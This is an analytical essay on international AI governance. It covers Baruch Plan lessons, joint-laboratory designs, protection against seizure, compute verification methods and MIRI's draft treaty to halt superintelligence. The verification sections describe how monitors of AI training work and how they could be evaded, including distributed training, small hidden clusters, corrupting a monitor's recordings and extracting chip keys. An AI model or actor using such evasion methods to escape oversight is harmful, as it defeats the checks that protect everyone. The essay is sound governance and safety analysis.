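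The Soviet position did move slightly. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

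Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

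### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology was. Private companies lead its development, much of the science is public and the economy already depends on it. Nuclear plants and tests are also easier to detect than AI development. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, having more of them adds little, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. The bombing of Hiroshima had also made the danger of atomic weapons clear by 1946.

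Other differences make an AI agreement look easier. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 1946 had more directly opposed interests and knew less about each other than those of 2021. An AI agreement would also not require one side to give up a finished weapon that the other lacked, although the leader would still have to give up its lead.

In both cases, it is hard to draw a line between safe and dangerous work. The 1946 plans relied partly on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which countries could supposedly use in reactors but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such materials are not technically possible. A limit of 10^24 FLOP could fail in a similar way if a developer found a way to turn a permitted model into a dangerous one.

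The order of steps would be difficult for AI too. If China had to declare its chips and data centres before American developers stopped training, it would take the same risk that the Soviet Union refused to take. If American developers had to stop first, they could lose their lead to a covert project. Smaller, simultaneous steps would reduce what either side could lose at once, but would take longer to end the risk period.

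ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* treats the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly, citing the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency that followed in 1957. Partial enforcement is reasonable for nuclear weapons, which have spread to nine countries without a nuclear war so far. But a single uncontrolled AI takeoff could cause a catastrophe, so a system that let a few projects through would reduce the risk without ending it.

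### Intelsat for AGI

Supporters of a joint laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre. Miotti and Wasil use the phrase for MAGIC. CERN shows that many countries can share an expensive scientific facility. But nobody else has paid for a particle collider as large as CERN's, whereas several companies already train frontier models and expect to profit from them.

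Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on a commercial precedent, Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Will MacAskill turns the idea into a draft treaty. He calls the draft a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

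The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the chip supply. The founders would invest in the project, hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and ban frontier training elsewhere. Other countries could buy shares. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limits would get some of the profits and access to certain models, while violators would lose all AI-related trade.

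Votes would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would decide most issues, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing its basic values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

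The second condition is the stronger check on the United States. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, which might give it a two-thirds majority on its own. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four founders could block a major decision.

MacAskill would let China join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Even if China bought all 23%, it would have well under the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. The Soviet Union turned down a plan that removed its veto, and this plan would give China less say than that one offered the Soviet Union. MacAskill accepts that a project led by democracies is less likely to include China than one under the UN, and that leaving China out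 could lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers the project led by democracies because he thinks it is more feasible and would avoid deadlock in the Security Council.

The limit on outside work is also much looser than MAGIC's. Members would need approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, although the organisation could change the figure. According to Anthropic's chief architect, most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of that limit. Unless the members lowered the limit at once, companies could keep racing with training runs below it.

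A 2026 proposal for an international organisation controlling compute would gather most of the chips used to train and run frontier AI into a few monitored sites. It is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the heavy industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952. The organisation could restrict a misbehaving member's access to AI, and about 30% of the members, acting together, could remotely switch off dangerous projects.

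| Design | Who decides | Work outside | Protection against seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A UN authority, with no veto over punishment | Authority licenses safe work and bans the rest | Plants spread around the world, and punishment for seizure |
| MAGIC | No voting rule proposed | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | A neutral host country, such as Singapore |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on most questions; six of nine founders also needed for major ones | Approval needed above 10^27 FLOP | Half the compute outside the United States, off-switches and divided model weights |
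| Organisation controlling compute | An executive that member states appoint and oversee | Limit that falls as AI becomes more efficient | Off-switches that a minority of members can use, with military strikes as a last resort |

### Whether the laboratory could cause a takeoff

A monopoly reduces the number of dangerous projects but does not make the remaining ones safe. If competing developers would run ten risky projects a year and a joint laboratory ran only one, the laboratory would take a century to accumulate the risk they would reach in a decade. That is a large gain, but the laboratory ends the risk period only if it solves the control problem or permanently stops running risky projects.

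MAGIC must stop unless its researchers can prove a system safe. MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence, and he proposes funding training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He acknowledges that this would speed up AI development, but he hopes it would give the project a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, since even pauses of a few months could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion.

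The draft treaty counts deployment as a major decision, but not starting a training run or using a model inside the project to do AI research. Members would adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and development would have to follow it, but within that policy the United States could decide alone how fast to go. A fast takeoff could therefore happen inside the laboratory before anyone voted on whether to release anything. The treaty would be safer if the founders had to vote again before development could continue past each agreed level of ability.

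A joint laboratory removes the fear of losing to a rival, but sharing its benefits could add to the pressure against pausing. Governments that have invested heavily in return for profits or new medicines will want results soon, and a pause would delay them.

A successful laboratory would also have extraordinary power. MacAskill considers the concentration and abuse of power a drawback of an international project compared with regulated private companies. He thinks an international project would be better in this respect than a purely American one, because several governments could restrain one another. He also expects democratic governments to demand checks because they would fear domination by a partner. How much this matters depends on what follows AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, raise the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress and competitors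 soon catch up. A monopoly would then confer much less power, but it would also be harder to maintain.

### Seizure by the host country

The 1946 plans addressed the risk that a country might seize the Authority's plants, mainly by spreading plants and stockpiles so that no country gained a decisive advantage from those on its soil. According to the Atomic Archive text, a seizure would be a clear warning, and other countries could respond with the facilities on their own territory. Baruch also proposed making seizure a punishable offence. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country might need 12 months to make a bomb after taking a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret.

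A host government that took over a data centre running a superintelligence might be able to start using it the same day. The other members would need safeguards that worked immediately and without the host's help.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it is stable, has technical expertise and is on good terms with both the United States and China. A small host would be less able than a superpower to use a stolen model to dominate the world, but it would also be less able to defend the site against a superpower. Singapore also has little spare land or electricity, and it restricted new data centres for about three years until 2022.

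MacAskill proposes putting half the computing power in the United States, partly to persuade it to join, and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches. A switch that needs a stop signal is of little use if the host country can cut the cable. Chips that shut down unless they regularly receive permission to continue would be harder to capture, though the host's engineers would have physical access to them and might find a way to bypass the requirement.

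He would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders had to cooperate to unlock them. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives a different point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key, but one member alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a more complicated curve, six members out of nine can be required to find the key.

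This protects a stored copy of the model. But to run the model, a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights in its chips' memory, so a host that seized the data centre while the model was running might be able to copy them. MacAskill includes the measure only "if technically feasible". An American government would probably also have jurisdiction over the contractor's staff, since the possible contractors he names are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. With those people and half of the project's computing power, it could train a replacement.

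The organisation controlling compute would go further by placing its data centres in remote areas, where member states could bomb them with fewer deaths. A host country would then gain less from seizing them, but the arrangement would depend on the threat of war, as the Baruch Plan did. Allowing 30% of the members to switch off a project makes it hard for a powerful host to keep one running against their wishes. It also lets a minority demand concessions by threatening a shutdown, particularly once members rely on the project's AI for essential services. That risk may be acceptable during a takeoff, when stopping by mistake is usually less dangerous than failing to stop.

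A host government willing to seize the laboratory by force would ignore the voting rules, but the rules can make seizure less tempting by giving the host enough influence that it does not need to take more. MacAskill's proposal to give the United States 52% of the vote does this, but it leaves the other members with less control. His treaty is also only interim, and the members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived before they agreed, the other founders might have to negotiate when the United States needed them least.

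### A project without the United States or China

MacAskill thinks other democracies could push the United States into a joint project by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, supply China instead or build their own AI. He considers such threats unlikely now but more plausible if governments come to believe AGI is close. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) works out what these democracies would have to do to build their own AI. He wrote it after the US government had used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading AI model, and had cut off its allies as a side effect.

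Leicht estimates that a frontier project by "middle powers" would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for around 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $65 billion would pay for staff, many of whom the project would have to hire away from American laboratories. About $80 billion would buy political support, for instance by subsidising electricity bills. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch.

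The harder problem is American pressure. The United States could stop the sale of chips, which come almost entirely from one American company, Nvidia. It could also offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls if they left. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely core. To discourage defection, members would irrevocably commit most of their money and equipment.

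The coalition's members could answer a chip embargo by withholding the machines and materials that American chip companies need. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and considers it very risky, because it would use up much of the coalition's leverage just to keep the chips coming. The members could then hardly use the same leverage to win a say in an American project. Leicht concludes that governments will not pay for the plan in practice.

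This weakens MacAskill's threat of a rival project, but the threat may still work. He asks the United States for fairly little, so the threats behind the request may not need to be very credible. But if the middle powers did carry out the threat, they would add another frontier developer to the race. Leicht's project is designed to match American AI and free its members from dependence on it. It would make the world safer only if its members could give it up in exchange for a joint laboratory and a ban on all others, and the United States and China would both have to agree.

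## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Whether states share one laboratory or only promise to limit their own, each needs a way to find out if another is secretly training a stronger model. Such checks are called verification. Most proposals focus on computing power because frontier AI requires it, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is largely about how inspectors could find the world's AI chips and then establish that nobody is using the known ones for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart assume that any cheater would be a state willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. Ideally, the checks would make a secret training run take more than 100 times as long. They also assume that the great powers badly want an agreement, which those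 powers have not shown so far.

Methods of checking compliance differ in how much the inspected country has to allow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) places satellites and spying at the low end because they need little or no permission. Inspections require the country's consent, and some other checks require rules about how companies build chips.

### Finding the chips

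If an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run lasting 100 days would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts often use as a unit. Each H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over 100 days. Smaller runs need proportionally fewer chips and less power, at roughly one kilowatt per chip.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | View from a satellite |
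|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Usually recognisable as a data centre |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Little or nothing distinctive |

A stricter limit is therefore harder to police. The bottom row is the limit proposed for the MAGIC laboratory.

The last column is based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW threshold for detection rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all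 the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres than the classifier was, but a state that deliberately hides a site could also make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed cluster of even 100,000 chips.

Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 MW is noticeable, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw loads like that. A 0.1 MW cluster doesn't stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

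Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines these plants need. A shared register recording the owner and location of every new chip is technically possible now.

Older chips are the bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those chips are about as good as H100s, 3% of them would be enough for the forbidden run. A register covering 99% of the world's chips would still miss enough for almost seven such runs at once.

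Intelligence agencies can look for the missing chips by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and watching specialists. They already have these methods and don't need permission to use them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking. But third parties find the evidence from these methods hard to verify, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion give other states good reason not to rely on a single agency's word.

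A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this kind of location tracking was two to four years away.

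The US Congress is considering requiring something similar through the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, heard from Nvidia's representatives in private that tracking is feasible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee version, which lets the Commerce Department choose between location signals, audits and other methods. That version applies to chips in foreign countries, so it would give China no assurance about chips in the United States.

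### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could begin counting chips in declared data centres within months of an agreement, and would need to examine only a random sample for misuse. If a share f of the chips is misused, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains no misused chips is (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore requires a sample of about 300 if 1% of the chips are misused, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

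The total number of chips hardly affects these sample sizes, but it determines how many chips each percentage represents. In a country with ten million chips, 1% is 100,000, over three times the 29,000 that the forbidden run needs. To catch a run of that size, inspectors would need to sample about 1,000 chips.

Inspectors could also spread their checks over several months. If 1% of the chips stay misused, checking 100 random chips a month gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within three months, but a 100-day training run would be nearly over by then. The visits also have to be unpredictable. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the American bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would give a cheater time to move the evidence.

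Inspectors cannot tell what a chip did last month by looking at it. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution that most later schemes build on. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records. States would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could stockpile chips outside the system.

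Inspectors check a record by re-running part of the work. The developer keeps copies of the model from different stages of training, together with the code and data. Inspectors choose a few stages at random, repeat the training from one copy and check whether the result matches the next. This can expose a false account of declared work, but it cannot detect work that the developer left out.

Inspectors can close that gap by accounting for how the chips' time was used. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available over 100 days, and the forbidden run needs 2.9 million. If inspectors confirm that 4.5 million went to permitted work, the remaining 500,000 are too few for the run. However, six such data centres would together have 3 million unexplained chip-days, which would be enough if they could train one model jointly. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained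 chip-days across all the large data centres.

Network monitoring can make joint training harder. Chips that train one model together usually exchange large updates, while running a finished text-only model (inference) requires much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. This is probably the most practical check for an agreement that has to start soon, because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment. However, it would hamper permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might weaken it by needing less communication.

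*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Each fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and different data would almost certainly give a different code. The operator keeps the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the operator has to show that the declared work matches that day's fingerprints. The design is still only schematic.

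Power sensors have detected hidden AI training in the laboratory. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of current. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and one caught only 43% of cases when the training was disguised in a way not covered by its examples. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, with a typical delay of three seconds.

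The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. The experiment used a small model and did not include an operator who adapts to the monitor. If an operator corrupts the recordings from which the monitor learns, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure.

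Whistleblowers can reveal violations that technical monitoring doesn't detect, including a secret site. Suppose each person who knows about a covert project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. As AI takes over more research, a covert project may need fewer people, which would weaken this check.

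Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. They expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable until research and engineering make substantial progress.

Some of that work has begun. The July 2026 petition from AI company employees also asked for tools built with international coordination (Fortune, 2026). Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that monitors the network traffic of a rack of H200s and re-runs their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has equipped racks of H100s as a test bed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These are the builders' own accounts.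 Both projects try Shavit's approach on real hardware, but a forbidden run would involve thousands of times more chips than Kimpson's experiment.

### Devices attached to chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put several of these checks into one device. A small secure processor sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare its memory with the declared work or control which other chips it communicates with. The design is flexible because the parties can later give the processor new rules.

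In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of the technology in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They expected a more secure version, built into the chip itself, to take three to five years. Two years later, the technology is still not ready for use in a treaty.

Rival states would also have to trust the device. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point to suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. To prevent such hidden flaws, countries could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Or two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

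Even a well-designed device can be compromised in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices to destruction or close to it. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With about 3,000 compromised devices, the chance would be 95%. But a thief may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the sample would almost certainly miss it. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want cameras and foreign observers in the factories, and random allocation of devices so that no buyer can count on getting a compromised batch.

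### Reporting violations or preventing them

FlexHEGs make two kinds of agreement possible. In one, the devices report what chips have done and governments decide how to respond. In the other, the devices enforce the rules themselves. A chip might need a licence that expires unless an international regulator renews it, or it might block any training run above the limit.

An agreement may be more stable if monitoring devices only report on AI training than if they can also block it. Suppose a state finds a way around the devices and trains in secret for three months before the others notice. If the devices only report, its rivals can resume training at once, and the cheater has gained about three months. If the devices also block training, the rivals must first agree on new rules or replace the devices. If that takes six months, the cheater gains about nine. A smaller lead gives states less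 reason to cheat and less reason to fear that others will.

This argument holds only if three months would not be decisive. Similarly, War on the Rocks says a possible US–China rule that both sides declare large training runs in advance would appeal to both only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly. In a fast takeoff, such a lead might produce one. Reporting also keeps the sides equal by letting them all race again, so a violation or even a false alarm could restart the risk period. Chips that block forbidden work would be better at preventing a takeoff, as long as nobody found a way around them.

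Governments would probably accept reporting more easily than a device that lets foreign governments stop their chips. A defence ministry that relies on AI would be reluctant to install such a device.

### When less compute is enough

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute. Suppose they halve the operations needed for a given capability every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A capability that now takes 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 7,200 chips after two years and about 230 after seven. Satellites could no longer detect such a project after about 18 months.

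States can lower the limit to keep up, but then they have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Checks on known chips still work as the limit falls, but they cost more because each chip is checked separately. Records of new chips also remain useful. If an agreement registered every new chip from the start, the only concern would be chips already hidden, which would gradually wear out. Each year without an agreement adds more older chips for inspectors to trace.

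Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, also makes a run harder to detect. The 29,000 chips could be in 29 buildings that each use about 1 MW. Inspectors could not find these sites by looking for large buildings, though counting chips would still work. Companies have little reason to accept the extra cost and slower communication, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might. They think inspectors may need to monitor clusters of around 5,000 chips or even fewer.

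States could instead try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. That is harder to check, because much of the research may consist of AI models writing code and testing ideas. A sensor that distinguishes training from inference might not be able to distinguish a data centre running automated AI researchers from one answering customers' questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that companies already use automatic filters to detect prohibited uses of their models. Adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the filters cover everything would be very difficult. If self-improvement drives a fast takeoff, a limit on training alone would leave much of the process unchecked.

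### Military secrets and government sites

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why the need to check compliance can prevent an agreement. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack it. If the state can't show compliance without also exposing itself to attack, the two sides cannot make a deal. This fear is reasonable, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had spied on Iraq under cover of UN weapons inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), drawing on nuclear, chemical and biological precedents, also treats the balance between transparency and security as a design problem for AI agreements.

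AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because someone who copies a model's weights needs only chips to use them, whereas building a warhead from a stolen design still takes a factory and nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government might one day guard its model code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Technical checks can limit how much inspectors learn about secret work. For example, a trusted data centre could re-run the work and report only whether the declaration about it was true. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, a workable scheme is possible with special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres and one data centre that both sides have verified, but detailed checks on AI in weapons and similar mobile devices face severe political obstacles. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*,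 Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) stress that the two countries would need research on verification that both trust.

Government ownership affects every method, though not equally. Most of the changes listed here are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | What changes at a government site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Makers know many buyers, but states share no register | Military purchases may be secret, so makers would need a duty to report them |
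| Satellites and power records | In use, but weak below about 10 MW | Satellites still work, but the state can withhold or falsify power records |
| Intelligence | In use | The site is better guarded, and discovery of a spy could cause a diplomatic crisis |
| Inspectors | Ready if states grant access | The state can restrict visits on security grounds |
| Network monitoring | Designs and a small pilot | The equipment would sit on a secret network |
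| Re-running declared work | Small pilot | The state must trust the shared data centre with military code |
| Devices attached to chips | In development | The military may fear foreign back doors and off-switches |
| Whistleblowers | Ready, with some precedents | Reporting to foreigners may be a serious crime |

Private sites are also easier to inspect because a government that has signed an agreement can order a company to admit inspectors, and may have no wish to protect the company. When the government runs the site itself, it has a reason to refuse the access it is supposed to guarantee.

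A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let sensitive sites replace some visits by foreign inspectors with automated checks. That is sensible once the automated checks work, but until then, the sites that inspectors most need to see would get the least reliable checks. Treating a refusal of access as a breach would help, and Baker and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation.

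The most reliable alternative is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without learning anything about its software. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring, because they would lose the economic benefits of running existing models. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause agreed today would probably begin with closed data centres, inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let those data centres reopen. Without such tools, each government would have to forgo AI in its economy, and perhaps in its armed forces, for as long as the agreement lasted.

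## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, for decades if necessary, but let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for negotiators to revise, and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

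They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that governments don't accept risks anywhere near this high from other technologies. Their proposal is the most direct answer to Dewey's problem of all the coordination proposals, because it would stop every risky project instead of slowing some or merging them.

### Two founders with vetoes

The United States and China would have to join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both halted but left other countries free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments together to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country.

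Under Article III, the two countries form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can add members later. A Coalition Technical Body handles day-to-day work: it tracks chips, checks training runs and updates definitions. Its director-general can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

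The consensus rule weakens enforcement against the founders. Article X lets members request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the whole Council has to approve it. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own site, and probably also a ruling that it had broken the treaty. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping a similar veto in 1946. The draft gives both founders a veto and relies on each to watch the other with its own intelligence agencies.

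### What the limits allow

Articles IV and V set limits on training and on clusters of chips.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
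| Running models that predate the treaty | Allowed |
| Cluster of up to 16 H100s or the equivalent | May stay outside monitored sites |
| Larger cluster | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed that limit. Assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the slower rate used earlier for the 29,000-chip example, each would take two and a half times as long.

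Eight such clusters, secretly linked, could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months. The treaty counts linked chips as one cluster, so this would be illegal but hard to detect. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. Members have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared sites. Under an appendix to the draft, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day and above 100 chips by day 100, but would take about two years to reach the smallest, well past the 120-day deadline.

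Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Article VI would require chip factories to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips, and would let the Council cap yearly production. Article VII would provide for checks on how people use the chips and require owners to switch off any that inspectors cannot verify.

The training limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop developers from greatly improving those models. It applies to each run, so negotiators would also need a rule for repeated runs on the same model.

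### A run on each side of the limit

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model from scratch with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ban's threshold. On 300 H100s, this would take about five weeks at the speed the draft assumes. The company would have to use a declared site because the cluster has more than 16 chips.

Before the run starts, the company's government reports it to the Technical Body with a FLOP estimate, and gives the Technical Body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then have to approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or ask for changes, and they check that the company uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the Technical Body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Under Article XIII, it can also test the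 finished model to check whether the limits are still low enough.

A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is only 22% larger, but the government has to forbid it, or stop and report it if it has already begun. The Technical Body can exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless a founder objects.

Without an exemption, the larger run could provoke an attack. Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and Article XII allows force against such attempts. Under this presumption, other states don't have to prove what a developer intended, which they could hardly do in time. But it also makes honest mistakes dangerous, and MIRI acknowledges that experts have not settled exactly how to count FLOP.

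### Restrictions on research

A limit on FLOP loses its value if researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. One invention alone, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

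Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The Technical Body classes each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue under monitoring, but members may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, remains legal.

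Article IX requires each member to penalise violations. It also lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. A legal ban could slow a field of that size considerably, since most researchers want to publish and have ordinary careers. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

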